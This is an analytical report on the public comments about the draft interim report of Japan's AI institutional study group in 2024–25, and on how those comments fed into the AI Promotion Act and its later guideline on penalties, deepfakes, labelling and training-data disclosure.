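# Public comments on the interim report of Japan's AI institutional study group, December 2024 to February 2025

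## The draft report, the consultation and the people who answered it

From 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, the Japanese government asked the public to comment on a draft report about how Japan should govern artificial intelligence. Two expert panels had written the draft as groundwork for the country's first law on AI. The government received 4,557 comments, and the panels adopted a revised report on 4 February 2025. In May, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed that law, the AI Promotion Act (formally the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, Act No. 53 of 2025).

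### The two panels and their draft

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) advises the government on AI policy and reports to a committee of all cabinet ministers. In July 2024 the government created the AI institutional study group (AI制度研究会) under the council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the council and also chaired the study group.

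The study group had fourteen members. Most were academics, lawyers or people from the technology industry, including employees of NTT, Fujitsu and NEC. One member came from an association of consumer advisers. In August and September 2024 the group heard fifteen outside witnesses, listed at the back of the final report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, a bank, a parcel delivery company, the city of Kobe and the Japanese AI developers Preferred Networks and ABEJA. No organisation of authors, artists or performers was among the witnesses, and some of the people who later commented complained about this.

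The draft, *中間とりまとめ（案）* ("interim report, draft"), starts with the low use of generative AI in Japan, where only 9.1% of people used it, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. The study group also cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, while 77% thought AI needed regulation. The group took these figures to mean that people were uneasy and Japan was falling behind, so the government had to make AI more trustworthy to increase its use.

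The study group still argued against strict rules. It wrote that Japanese companies take compliance seriously and might respond to new rules by holding back from research and new services more than the rules required. It therefore wanted the government to rely on existing laws and on soft law, meaning voluntary guidelines with no legal sanction. In its view, new legal regulation should cover only matters where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily.

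Within that limit, the draft made three main proposals. The first was a stronger coordinating body at the centre of government (司令塔, literally "control tower") and a national AI strategy. The study group wanted both written into law so that the body would have clear authority to ask ministries for cooperation.

The draft next proposed a voluntary government guideline for companies, in line with the Hiroshima Process, the 2023 G7 initiative that produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan already had a similar document, the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries had published in April 2024. The draft did not make very clear how the two guidelines would relate to each other.

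The third proposal was for the government to gather information on how companies develop and use AI, look into serious incidents, advise the companies involved and tell the public what it had learned. Because none of this would work without the companies' help, the study group wanted a legal basis for asking firms in Japan and abroad to cooperate. It proposed no sanction for firms that refused, but suggested that writing companies' duties into a statute could in itself exert some discipline.

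For medical devices, self-driving cars and essential infrastructure, the study group left matters to the ministries that already regulate them.

### The timetable, and a bill already in drafting

The study group last reviewed the draft at 8:30 on the morning of 26 December 2024. According to the study group's minutes (2024), one member argued against penalties as a first step, because companies would then fixate on the details of their duties. Another expected the public comments to bring all sorts of opinions and thought that what mattered was how the government ran the system afterwards. At 10:00 both panels met for half an hour at the Prime Minister's office and approved the draft for public comment.

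On 26 December, the day before the consultation opened, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba instructed his ministers to prepare a bill along the lines of the draft and submit it to the Diet soon, according to the minutes of that day's joint meeting (2024). He also announced an "AI strategy headquarters" made up of the whole cabinet. Jiji Press treated the matter as settled, reporting the same day in *Japan Panel Seeks Law to Gain Cooperation from AI Developers* (2024) that the council had adopted the report.

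The consultation ran for four weeks, over the New Year holiday. The panels adopted the final report on 4 February 2025, twelve days after comments closed. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February and the Diet passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act came into force on 4 June, and the parts on the national plan and the headquarters followed on 1 September.

Two Cabinet Office papers show how far the bill had got while the public was still submitting comments. Officials prepared both for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills before the cabinet approves them. The earlier paper, from December 2024, is titled with the bill's provisional name, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）*. It already outlines the law, including basic principles, a national AI plan, a headquarters under the Prime Minister, a government guideline and investigations into cases where AI harms people's rights.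 It has no chapter on penalties. The drafters modelled the bill on a 2014 act on health and medical research and asked for a cabinet decision in late February 2025.

The later paper, *ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025) ("points raised and responses to them"), is dated 20 January 2025, three days before comments closed. By then the bill had numbered articles and had been through at least one earlier round with the Bureau. Much of the paper is about grammar and precedent, but one exchange concerns companies' main worry. The Bureau had asked why Article 7 said that businesses using AI "must" cooperate with government measures. The Cabinet Office answered that these businesses expect to profit from a technology that can also contribute to crime, data leaks and copyright infringement, so they may bear some responsibility to help.

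The basic design was therefore in place before most people had commented, and possibly before anyone had. Someone who wrote in January to ask for a different kind of law was asking the government to abandon a bill that its lawyers were already refining. The public also did not get to comment on the bill itself. The December outline includes provisions that are not in the draft report, such as responsibilities for ordinary citizens.

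The comments could still have mattered. Three weeks between the final report and the cabinet decision was hardly enough time to write a bill from nothing, so some parallel drafting was almost unavoidable. The text was also still changing in January. In the same paper, the Cabinet Office softened a clause saying that Japan would "play a leading role" internationally to say that it would try to. Nobody had yet written the guideline, which would contain much of the practical detail. But every item in the January paper responds to a query from the Bureau, and officials traced none of the changes in it to a public comment.

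### Who answered

The secretariat of the two panels published the comments, with replies, on 4 February in a 68-page document, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) ("results of the call for opinions on the draft interim report", hereafter "the results document"). It reports 4,217 comments from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, so individuals supplied 93% of the total. The secretariat counted a submission as individual unless it could tell that an organisation had sent it, so the individual count may include a few small groups.

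The results document lists all 38 organisations in no particular order. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese companies | 16 | Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC, NTT Data Group, SoftBank, LY Corporation (LINE and Yahoo), Yayoi, Bengo4.com, Acompany, AiCAN, ikura, Tavern, Chiteki Rieki, yosida Science, Yokota Giken, Ueno Motors |
| Foreign technology companies and their Japanese arms | 7 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce Japan, Workday Japan |
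| Trade and industry bodies | 6 | Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), Japan Association of New Economy, AI Governance Association, Financial Data Utilizing Association, JIPDEC, Business Software Alliance |
| Rights holders | 6 | Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, Recording Industry Association of Japan, the planning department of the music copyright society JASRAC, Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA), Japan and International Motion Picture Copyright Association, Universal Music |
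| Consumer body | 1 | National association of consumer advisers |
| Others | 2 | National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, Japan Patent Attorneys Association |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Preferred Networks and ABEJA had testified to the study group but did not comment under their own names. The list includes no association of book publishers, novelists or manga artists, which is surprising given how much individuals wrote about copyright. Trade unions, bar associations, human rights groups, universities and local governments are also missing. People from any of these organizations may have commented as individuals.

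Several of the organisations that commented had already taken part in the study group's work. NEC, Fujitsu and the consumer advisers' association commented on a draft that their own people had helped to write, though the NEC employee sat on the study group for Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. NTT also had a member, and its subsidiary NTT Data Group commented. Google, Microsoft and Meta had appeared as witnesses in September. The consultation therefore gave many of these organisations a second or third chance to present their views, while it was presumably the first for most of the 1,868 individuals. This overlap is not improper, and it is probably hard to avoid in a field with so few large companies.

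### What each side wrote about

The secretariat sorted the comments by the part of the draft they addressed. The table shows the number of comments on each main part and their share of all comments.

| Part of the draft | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Law versus soft law | 975 (23%) | 41 (12%) |
| Introduction | 485 (12%) | 30 (9%) |
| Who the main actors in AI are | 456 (11%) | 23 (7%) |
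| Responding to risk | 293 (7%) | 25 (7%) |
| Transparency and proper conduct | 250 (6%) | 46 (14%) |
| Government investigation of serious incidents | 92 (2%) | 25 (7%) |
| Safety evaluation and certification | 50 (1%) | 15 (4%) |

Individuals concentrated on the passage where the study group chose guidelines over statutes, while organisations wrote most about transparency, where they might have to hand over information. The contrast is sharper across the draft's whole heading on improving safety, which covers transparency, certification and investigations. That heading drew 32% of the organisations' comments and 12% of the individuals'.

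The secretariat's summary of the themes is consistent with this. The secretariat found that individuals wrote mainly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation, and many of them demanded penalties, while organisations wrote mainly about investigations and certification.

These figures reflect the effort people put into commenting more than they reflect public opinion. They count comments, and one person could send several. Individuals sent a little over two each on average, and organisations about nine. Respondents also chose to take part, and someone angry about AI training had more reason to spend part of the New Year holiday on a government form than someone who was content. The survey figures in the draft are a better guide to what the Japanese public thought, although they show little about what regulation people had in mind when 77% agreed that AI "needs regulation".

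### How to read the replies

Most of the results document consists of two columns, with comments on the left and the government's replies on the right. The comments are a selection, described in the column heading as the "main" ones, and the secretariat edited some of them, according to a note on the cover. Organisations are identified by name after each comment, but individuals are listed only as "individual", so a reader cannot tell how many of them made a given point.

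The selection also omits six of the 38 organisations, which never appear by name beside a comment. Three are small firms, and the other three are JASRAC, the motion picture copyright association and Universal Music, which make up half of the rights holders that took part. The document gives no reason for this. The six may have repeated what others had said, or the secretariat may have merged their points with another organisation's.

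The replies are short and mostly standard. The most common one notes the comment and adds that the secretariat expects it to serve as a reference in future policy work. The Japanese wording is a prediction and commits nobody to anything. A shorter version only notes the comment, and the secretariat used it both for praise and for proposals it did not take up. Sometimes it added an explanation. For instance, when JEITA suggested calling it "desirable" for people to be able to judge an AI system's safety from third-party certificates, the secretariat replied that the passage described a possibility without judging whether it was good. Other replies promise a revision, either "as you point out" or "in light of" the comment.

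Of the approximately 125 reply boxes, about 87 contain the standard wording about future policy. Another 12 only note the comment, 8 note it and add an explanation, and the remaining 18 contain a promise of a revision.

A promised revision is evidence that some words changed, but the reader has to compare the two reports to find out which. The secretariat often answered several comments in one box, and the comments did not always agree. In a box on training data, JEITA wanted developers to pass on only what the next company in the chain needed, while the newspaper association wanted a legal duty to disclose. The secretariat answered both, and three other comments, with a single line saying it would revise the text in light of the opinions. In another box, it promised to revise in response to two comments that mostly supported the draft as it stood.

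Many of the 18 are also very small. NEC pointed out that the draft misnamed a Hiroshima Process document. Microsoft noted that President Trump had revoked the American executive order that the draft described as current policy. An individual suggested adding the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to a table of relevant laws. The secretariat accepted all three.

Organisations did better than individuals here. Ten of the 18 boxes contain comments only from organisations, four only from individuals, and four from both. This must be partly because the two groups sent different kinds of comments. Companies and trade bodies have staff who go through a draft line by line and propose new wording, and a secretariat in a hurry can accept a correction far more easily than a demand for a different law.

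### The meeting of 4 February

The two panels met again for half an hour on 4 February 2025, with the results document and a revised report before them. According to the minutes (2025), the secretariat summarised the comments, went through the main changes and said that these did not essentially alter the content. The secretariat was assessing its own work, but nobody at the meeting disputed the assessment. One member agreed that the basic thinking had not changed much and thought the text now took more concerns into account.

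The members drew different lessons from the comments. One took them as a reason to avoid excessive regulation. Another said that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation, and asked for a system that would work in practice. A third worried that one serious accident could suddenly turn the public against AI. The Digital Minister, Masaaki Taira, had told them at the start that the government would not change its basic stance of making Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world.

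Matsuo then asked whether everyone accepted the revised text. No one objected, and the panels removed "draft" from the title. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, promised to keep the comments that had not led to changes as a reference for later policy, and said the government aimed to submit the bill in the Diet session then under way.

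## Calls for penalties, deepfake rules and labels on AI content

The individuals who asked for penalties mostly cited harm that they said was already happening. In the results document, the secretariat grouped seven of their comments under a heading on the need for legal regulation and penalties. The most detailed one was about deepfake pornography (sexual images of real people made with AI), threats and abuse by AI users against artists, and data-collecting bots that disrupt other people's businesses. Its writer argued that no clear penalties covered these things and that voluntary action by companies and users had limits.

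Some of the seven commenters proposed specific rules. One wanted a law requiring people to state when they had used AI and for which part of a work, with strict rules at first that the government could relax as the technology improved. Another wanted legally binding limits to stop AI services from producing sexual images of identifiable people, even for private use.

Comments elsewhere in the document explain why some people thought existing law was too weak in practice. One individual wrote that people in Japan rarely sue, partly because of the cost, so victims give up. Others asked for a government office to help people whose photos or drawings had been misused with AI, or who faced harassment involving AI. One person wrote that companies adopting AI were also getting abuse from its opponents on social media.

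The published comments contain no figures on these issues, but the study group's own draft includes a survey of 4,000 people by a Japanese research centre. In that survey, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI crime, the most common request. Respondents were not asked whether they wanted new offences or better enforcement of existing ones.

### The case for soft law

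Microsoft strongly supported the soft-law approach and praised the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. Google argued that existing laws regulate AI in many ways and that building on them would avoid excessive regulation. Salesforce also wanted the government to start from existing law and voluntary effort. It warned that rules unique to Japan could hold back research there and raise costs for Japanese companies that sell abroad.

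None of the published comments from these three companies discusses deepfake pornography or harassment. The companies wrote about duties on companies, while many of the individuals wrote about people who misuse AI. These can be separate issues. A new offence of making sexual deepfakes would put very little burden on Google, but it could be hard for the company to comply with a duty to block such images in every product.

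In its case for soft law, the study group had argued that Japanese companies take compliance seriously and might overreact to strict rules. JEITA, the electronics industry association, replied that the character of Japanese firms was the wrong starting point because foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. SoftBank feared that some foreign firms would weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and move into grey areas. Japanese companies' respect for the law also has little bearing on anonymous individuals who make deepfakes at home.

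The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group led by the Rakuten founder Hiroshi Mikitani, took a middle position. It argued that penalties could discourage research and innovation, and that the law should instead work through "certain duties and responsibilities". In its full submission, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024, a misprint for 2025), it proposed that the government write a national plan and a guideline, then find out what companies were doing, and then add further rules only if they proved necessary.

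This was close to the study group's own view that duties in a statute could have some effect by themselves. The group accepted that penalties let public bodies compel compliance, but thought that penalties could hold back a field's development and take a long time to define. The draft called laws with duties but no penalties "laws without regulation". The AI Governance Association found this confusing, and the final report changed the phrase to "laws without penalties". The new phrase was also a better description of the bill that officials were already drafting, which had no chapter on penalties.

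The argument is most convincing for large companies that care about their reputation. A duty without a penalty is weakest against the bad actors that the association itself wanted the government to investigate, and against the foreign competitors that it feared would ignore Japanese rules.

### What the government offered in reply

The government answered the seven comments together, in a longer reply than usual. The secretariat promised two additions to the text and pointed to a passage already in it.

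One addition was a set of criminal cases, meant to show that the Penal Code and other laws already deal with the misuse of AI. In the final report, the panels described three:

- Someone replaced the faces of performers in a sexual video with those of celebrities and published it online. The offences were defamation and copyright infringement.
- Someone used generative AI to create a computer virus, which is an offence under the Penal Code.
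- Someone used generative AI to create a female character and cheat people out of money, which is fraud.

As these cases show, it is too strong to say that no clear penalties exist, because threats, defamation and fraud are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI.

But I-know-it-when-I-see-it cases of successful prosecution do not show that the law covers the whole problem, and the face-swapping case is a good illustration.

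Copyright in the original video belongs to whoever made it, not to the celebrity, and if AI generates the whole scene, there may be no original video whose copyright could be infringed. Defamation requires publication, and prosecutors in Japan can bring a case only if the victim files a complaint. Neither offence clearly covers someone who makes such images without sharing them, which was the concern of the individual who wanted limits on private use.

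Three cases also cannot show how often the law fails. The panels did not give the number of people who report deepfakes to the police or the share of reports that lead to charges, figures that would have been a much better test.

The other addition, made in response to people who had written that guidelines were not enough, gave examples of what the government guideline might contain. The panels wrote that it was important to consider points such as having developers reduce inappropriate outputs and share information about their systems' risks. They also mentioned training data.

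Finally, the secretariat pointed to a passage in which the study group wanted the government to consider whether regulation was needed for AI that causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to people's basic rights and interests. This passage leaves room for stricter law later, but it was already in the draft and the panels did not strengthen it. The secretariat in effect rejected the main request, for a law with penalties, although its reply counts as one of the 18 that promised a revision.

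### Figure 3: which laws cover which risks

The claim that existing law already deals with AI relies largely on Figure 3, a table in both versions of the report. It lists 14 risks, with an example of each and the main laws that apply. The laws listed in three rows differ between the draft and the final report. The lack of change in a fourth row also matters.

| Risk | Laws in the draft | Laws in the final report |
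|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Civil Code, Penal Code, child pornography law | The same, plus the Information Distribution Platform Act |
| Bias and discrimination | "Employment-related laws" and five others | "Labour-related laws" and the same five |
| Harmful interaction between humans and AI | None | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
| Loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | None | None |

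Individuals prompted all three changes. One pointed out that a law on the liability of internet providers, since renamed the Information Distribution Platform Act, is relevant to deepfakes because victims can use it to find out who posted them. Another noted that biased AI can affect people throughout their employment as well as when they are hired or leave. In response, the panels widened the name of the laws and added staff evaluations to the example. These two changes and the reply on penalties were the only promised revisions that responded solely to comments from individuals.

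The third change is the most questionable. The example in that row is a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI, despairs and dies by suicide. The row now lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention instead of "none", but that act is a framework law that mainly makes national and local government responsible for prevention policy. It sets no rules for how companies design or test chatbots, so the change gives those companies no new duties.

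JEITA agreed that the government should start from existing laws, and suggested looking for serious risks that those laws missed. If the government wanted a new law, JEITA thought it should centre on the risks marked "none" in Figure 3. In the draft, these were harmful human-AI interaction and loss of control of AGI, meaning a future AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human. The secretariat gave its standard reply about future policy. After the suicide prevention law was added to the table, loss of control was the only one of these risks still marked "none".

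JEITA's proposal used the table sensibly, but asking how well each law works would have been safer. A law can appear in Figure 3 because it deals with a subject, even if it leaves large gaps. NAFCA, which represents anime and film workers, identified one such gap. It wanted the report to name the use of people's voices without consent in pornography or defamation as a typical risk. It argued that publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity, do not protect ordinary people, and asked the government to consider new rights. The secretariat gave the standard reply. In both versions of the table, the deepfake row covers the misuse of synthesised voices in general, but its only example involving voices is telephone fraud.

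### Labels and watermarks

Compulsory labelling had broader support than penalties. The Recording Industry Association of Japan and several individuals wanted a legal duty to label AI-generated content so that people could recognise it. The association also wanted a duty to disclose who had made a deepfake, which would make it easier for victims to get a remedy.

NAFCA and individual commenters wanted to make digital watermarks and provenance records compulsory. A digital watermark is information embedded in a file to show that AI made it, and a provenance record is verifiable information about who created the file. One request was that watermarks should survive when someone crops an image or posts it on social media. This is difficult because people who want to deceive others have a strong reason to remove the mark.

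Businesses were more divided. Fujitsu emphasised developing technology to detect AI content and to let senders prove that their information is reliable. Chiteki Rieki, a small Japanese company, wanted any labelling duty to come from applying the law without special treatment for generative AI. The Japan Association of New Economy opposed penalties but asked the government to consider requiring AI services to tell users that they are using AI. It noted that the EU already required this by law and that the Hiroshima Process recommended watermarks.

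The secretariat gave Fujitsu its standard reply about future policy. It answered the other comments on labels and watermarks with one line promising to revise the text in light of them. The panels then added one sentence to the final report, saying that some other countries partly require companies to notify customers about AI services or label AI-generated content, and that Japan needed to watch this. They kept the draft's statement that watermarks and provenance records were important, but did not propose requiring either.

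The information about other countries was not entirely new, since the draft had already mentioned a Californian law on the transparency of AI-generated content. The panels made one other small change that the secretariat left out of its list of main revisions. In a passage about AI confusing consumers, they added that the government should consider technical measures. Neither change required anyone to label AI content.

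### From watching other countries to labelling "as needed"

People made the same demands again when the government asked for comments on an outline of its guideline in November 2025. The published summary of those comments lists penalties and compulsory labels first among the main opinions. By then people had more specific examples. One commenter described how a town's official account had warned residents about a bear after someone made a fake image of one with AI. The commenter feared that people would hesitate when a real bear appeared, and wanted compulsory labels and penalties for deepfakes.

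This time the government went a little further, replying that it had added text on technology for identifying AI-generated content. In the full draft of the guideline, it asked companies to implement this technology "as needed" and gave watermarks as an example.

Many people still wanted a duty to label AI content, according to the government's summary of the December comments. One individual argued that companies should always mark such content because even content made without bad intentions can mislead people later. Another wrote about an earthquake off Aomori on 8 December, after which a fake AI news item reportedly got more than 20,000 views on TikTok. This person wanted a label that even an elderly person with no technical knowledge could recognise at a glance, and argued that a watermark hidden in the file or a small mark in the corner would be no use in an emergency.

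That is a good argument for visible labels, at least for content that imitates news or emergency warnings. The government did not really engage with it, answering that companies' efforts should come first and that it would monitor the situation and keep reviewing how Japan governs AI. It gave a similar answer to a commenter who argued that years of soft law had let deepfakes and criminal misuse spread.

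One commenter wrote that watermarks are not a complete solution, and another proposed naming C2PA, a technical standard for provenance records. In response, the government agreed to a small change, adding "provenance management" to the examples.

On 19 December 2025, the cabinet-level AI headquarters adopted the final text, *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). According to the meeting's minutes, the communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, mentioned plans to develop technology against false information made with AI. On labelling, the government had moved from watching other countries to asking companies to act when they saw a need, but it still imposed no legal duty.

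Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required companies to make sure that chatbots identify themselves as AI and that deepfakes and other AI-generated content are labelled, according to TechNews 科技新報's *歐盟 AI 透明度新制 8 月上路，AI 生成內容須依法標示* (2026).

Penalties are again under discussion in Japan, this time for companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act discussed a draft proposal that would require these companies to take safety measures and report to the government, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The government could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties. The individuals who commented in January 2025 had mainly wanted penalties for people who misuse AI, including deepfake makers. The current Act only lets the government investigate, guide and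 advise, so it has no penalty for companies that leave AI-generated content unlabelled.

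## Creators' demands over training data

Developers train generative AI on huge collections of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. Japanese law is unusually favourable to these developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to copy a work without permission for data analysis, or for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the work expresses. The exception covers commercial developers and gives authors no right to opt out. Its main limit is that the copying must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

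In March 2024 a subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs published a legally non-binding interpretation of how this exception applies to AI. In its view, the exception does not protect a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, for example by training it further on pictures of one anime character. Imitating an artist's general style is usually lawful, because copyright does not cover style. The subcommittee also thought that copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis could cause unreasonable harm.

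An illustrator therefore usually could not refuse to let her work be used for AI training. If a developer had gone beyond the exception, she would find this hard to prove without knowing what was in the training data.

### What creators and their allies asked for

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wanted the government to strengthen copyright protection and make AI companies disclose their training data, according to the results document. The association gave two foreign examples. The EU's copyright directive lets rights holders opt out of training under certain conditions, and the US Department of Justice wanted websites to be able to refuse the use of their information in Google's search answers. Neither example involves a duty to disclose. The association could have found better precedents in the draft report, where the study group noted that the EU's AI Act and a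 2024 Californian law both require disclosure about training data.

The Recording Industry Association of Japan made a narrower request. It asked that AI companies keep records of the works they had used for training, and that the people concerned have a set procedure for obtaining this information quickly. Companies would not have to publish the records. This is probably the most practical of the demands, because it addresses much of the worry about trade secrets and still lets musicians find out whether a developer used their recordings.

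NAFCA, the anime and film workers' federation, objected to the study group's description of the AI industry. The draft names three main actors: developers, providers (companies that build AI into services) and users. NAFCA and some individuals wanted to add the people who provide training data, arguing that generative AI could not exist without them. The secretariat replied that the draft already mentioned these people as others to keep in mind. It does, in one sentence that also mentions data centres and researchers. Their absence from the main list matters because the study group then assigned responsibilities and information sharing according to the three main roles.

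NAFCA also wanted new rights over people's voices. The government calls content a key industry, but NAFCA thought it was contradicting itself by giving up its own citizens' rights while other countries protected theirs. NAFCA added that secrecy about training data also hurts honest developers, because even a company that has permission for everything cannot easily prove it. It hoped certification could solve this.

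Chiteki Rieki, the small company that also commented on labels, argued that the large platforms were too powerful for a fair market in training data to form, so creators could not get a proper price and Japanese content would lose value. The secretariat's summary of comments from companies less than five years old includes a related idea, that a right to prohibit unauthorised training would naturally create such a market. The logic is sound up to a point, since few companies pay for what they can legally take for free. But a right to refuse would probably help a newspaper or record label with a large archive much more than a single illustrator, whose pictures make almost no difference to a model.

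Individuals made the strongest demands. One wanted a ban on indiscriminate training and criminal penalties for training without permission. Copyright infringement is already a crime in Japan, so this demand would in practice mean narrowing Article 30-4. Another asked the government to support models such as Mitsua Likes, which has a "Fairly Trained" certificate for training only on data used with permission. A third suggested that the government consider training data and respect for copyright when it buys AI, which it could have done without changing copyright law.

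The secretariat gave nearly all of these comments its standard reply about future policy. The exceptions were NAFCA's point about data providers and the comments on disclosure, where it promised a revision.

### The complaint about the panel

Several individuals thought the government had heard from the wrong people and wanted rights holders on the study group and among its witnesses. The secretariat listed this request among the main opinions from individuals.

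The complaint was fair about the study group, which had no representative of creators among its members or witnesses. It was less accurate about the AI Strategy Council, whose eight members included Yohei Sadoshima, who runs Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. Commenters could not have learned this from the draft, which listed only the study group's members. The final report lists the members of both bodies.

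Having one agent on a council is still a poor substitute for hearing from authors' organisations. Copyright had its own forum at the Agency for Cultural Affairs, but the study group was also deciding what AI companies should disclose, and rights holders had an obvious interest in that. One more hearing would have been an easy way to answer the criticism.

The demand came up again in November 2025, when the government consulted on an outline of its national AI plan. One commenter wanted content owners, performers' and creators' groups, and experts sceptical of generative AI to sit on the bodies that run AI policy. According to the summary of those comments, the government answered that the plan already called for active cooperation between industry, academia and government.

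### The case against disclosure

Amazon asked the government to be cautious about requiring companies to disclose training data. It wanted the state to set basic principles and leave the method to companies, because a detailed list of requirements might include things they could not do. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade body, opposed disclosure requirements where the information might include trade secrets or intellectual property, raise privacy concerns or make networks less secure. Yayoi, which makes accounting software, feared that broad disclosure would discourage developers. It accepted an exception for AI that had become part of the country's infrastructure and posed serious risks to people.

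These are reasonable objections to publishing a whole dataset. A model's quality can depend heavily on how its developer chooses and filters the data, and a dataset scraped from the web is likely to include personal information. The objections are much weaker against the recording industry's proposal that companies keep records and answer specific requests. None of the three organisations' published comments addresses that proposal.

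JEITA argued that any duty should fall on the company that has the relevant information, because companies at different stages of the supply chain know different things. For example, a firm that rents a model from an American developer cannot say what the developer trained it on.

At least one company, SoftBank, also supported more control for authors. It wanted the government to promote machine-readable standards for authors to reserve their rights, including robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. This would give authors a practical way to refuse, but would not affect works that developers had already copied. SoftBank also received the standard reply.

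### Before and after

The panels changed two passages that bear on training data and left two others as they were.

| Subject | Draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the government guideline | No mention of training data | Important to consider points including that "appropriate transparency of training datasets should be supported" |
| Copyright and other intellectual property, in the introduction | No mention | Ministries have examined how the law applies to AI |
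| Sharing information about AI systems | Only as far as truly necessary | The same |
| People who provide training data | Among others to keep in mind | The same |

The new sentence on datasets was the main concession to creators, but it was not a new commitment. The secretariat explained in its list of changes that the additions to this passage were examples from the Hiroshima Process guiding principles, which Japan had already accepted. The panels used the wording on transparency but left out the part of the G7 principle on training data that encourages developers to respect intellectual property, including copyrighted content.

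The sentence falls well short of the duty that the newspaper association wanted. The panels only thought it important to consider dataset transparency for a voluntary guideline. They did not specify who should disclose what, who could ask for it or what would happen if a company refused. The word "appropriate" also allows almost any amount of disclosure.

In both versions, the study group wanted developers to pass information to providers, and providers to pass it to users, so that each could manage risks. This leaves out authors whose work is in the dataset. The study group also wanted to limit sharing to what was "truly necessary", partly because information about research is often confidential, and a developer could cite this passage to refuse a novelist's request.

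The sentence on intellectual property may even have been a slight setback for creators. The AI Governance Association had proposed saying that ministries needed to examine intellectual property and several other policy areas separately. The secretariat only noted the proposal, but the panels then wrote that ministries had examined intellectual property, while work on national security was continuing. The difference in tense may mean little, but someone who had just asked the government to reconsider Article 30-4 would reasonably take it to mean that the government regarded the subject as closed.

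### A second attempt, through the guideline

Creators raised their demands again when the government consulted on the guideline in November and December 2025. In the outline, the government asked companies to explain their training data within a "reasonable range" and suggested that they tell users their data collection policy. According to the summary of the November comments, one commenter objected that a policy would not be enough because rights holders needed to be able to identify the data a company had used. Others wanted developers to obtain consent before training.

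The government dealt with this in two footnotes to the full draft. In one, it asked for care over trade secrets. In the other, on requests to disclose training data, it left companies to judge whether disclosure was necessary and to respond appropriately.

This satisfied neither side. In the summary of the December comments, one critic asked what an appropriate response would be and wanted companies to respect rights holders' wishes instead of judging for themselves whether one was needed. Another commenter doubted that any Japanese law or international agreement called for transparency about training data. The commenter overlooked the G7's Hiroshima Process, although its principles are voluntary.

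The government then promised to merge the footnotes. The new one would say that it was desirable for companies to respond as far as possible, and that they were expected to consider requests sincerely and hold talks even where trade secrets were involved. This was a small improvement for creators, though companies could still refuse their requests.

Commenters also disagreed about payment. The draft guideline encouraged work on ways to share some of the profits from AI with data owners. One commenter warned against compulsory licences, arguing that a large model uses billions of sources and that finding and negotiating with thousands of rights holders would cost more than the research was worth. The commenter said that only rich companies could then afford to build AI. The government replied that it did not intend to make licences compulsory.

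Some individuals did not want a share of the profits. One argued that profit-sharing makes sense only for people who chose to share their work, and that the others needed a right to refuse and a way to see what was in the dataset. I think this is the strongest point in the exchange, because a payment scheme without a right to refuse would set a price for work its owner may not want to sell.

The newspaper association commented again in the consultation on the AI plan. It wrote that it had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news content, with no improvement, and that readers were now getting answers from AI without visiting the original site. It called for new legislation. Another commenter wanted the government to pay rights holders for any data it put into its own datasets, and to check when buying AI whether the developer had properly cleared the rights. The government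 promised to consider both comments in later policy. In response to the second, it also agreed to use more careful wording in the plan's passage on buying and using AI, but it did not promise payment.

### The draft code on intellectual property

The Cabinet Office's most detailed response was a separate draft code of principles on generative AI, intellectual property and transparency. The code works by "comply or explain": a company either follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. It has three principles:

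- AI companies publish an overview of their models, their training data and their measures to protect intellectual property.
- Someone preparing legal action can ask a company whether particular web addresses were among the sources of its training data.
- Someone who has used an AI system to generate content can make a similar request, showing the output and the prompt.

The second principle is close to the procedure the recording industry had wanted a year earlier, but it is voluntary, and creators can use it only if they are already preparing a case.

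The Japan Association of New Economy opposed much of the code in comments dated 26 January 2026. It argued, as JEITA had, that companies using another developer's model could not know what data it was trained on. It also feared that people without a real case would use requests to fish for information, and that answers about web addresses would reveal how a company collects its data. It said rights holders should go through the courts, which can order a party to produce documents and keep them confidential. It also cited a Diet resolution attached to the AI Promotion Act that asked the government not to demand excessive disclosure.

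The association's argument about what creators need was weaker. It said that technical details of a model would not help creators, because they want to know whether a company trained on their work. That is probably right, but the association wanted companies to be free to refuse to answer that question. It also wanted to remove the names of companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) from the disclosure list, although websites need those names to block AI crawlers while still letting search engines in.

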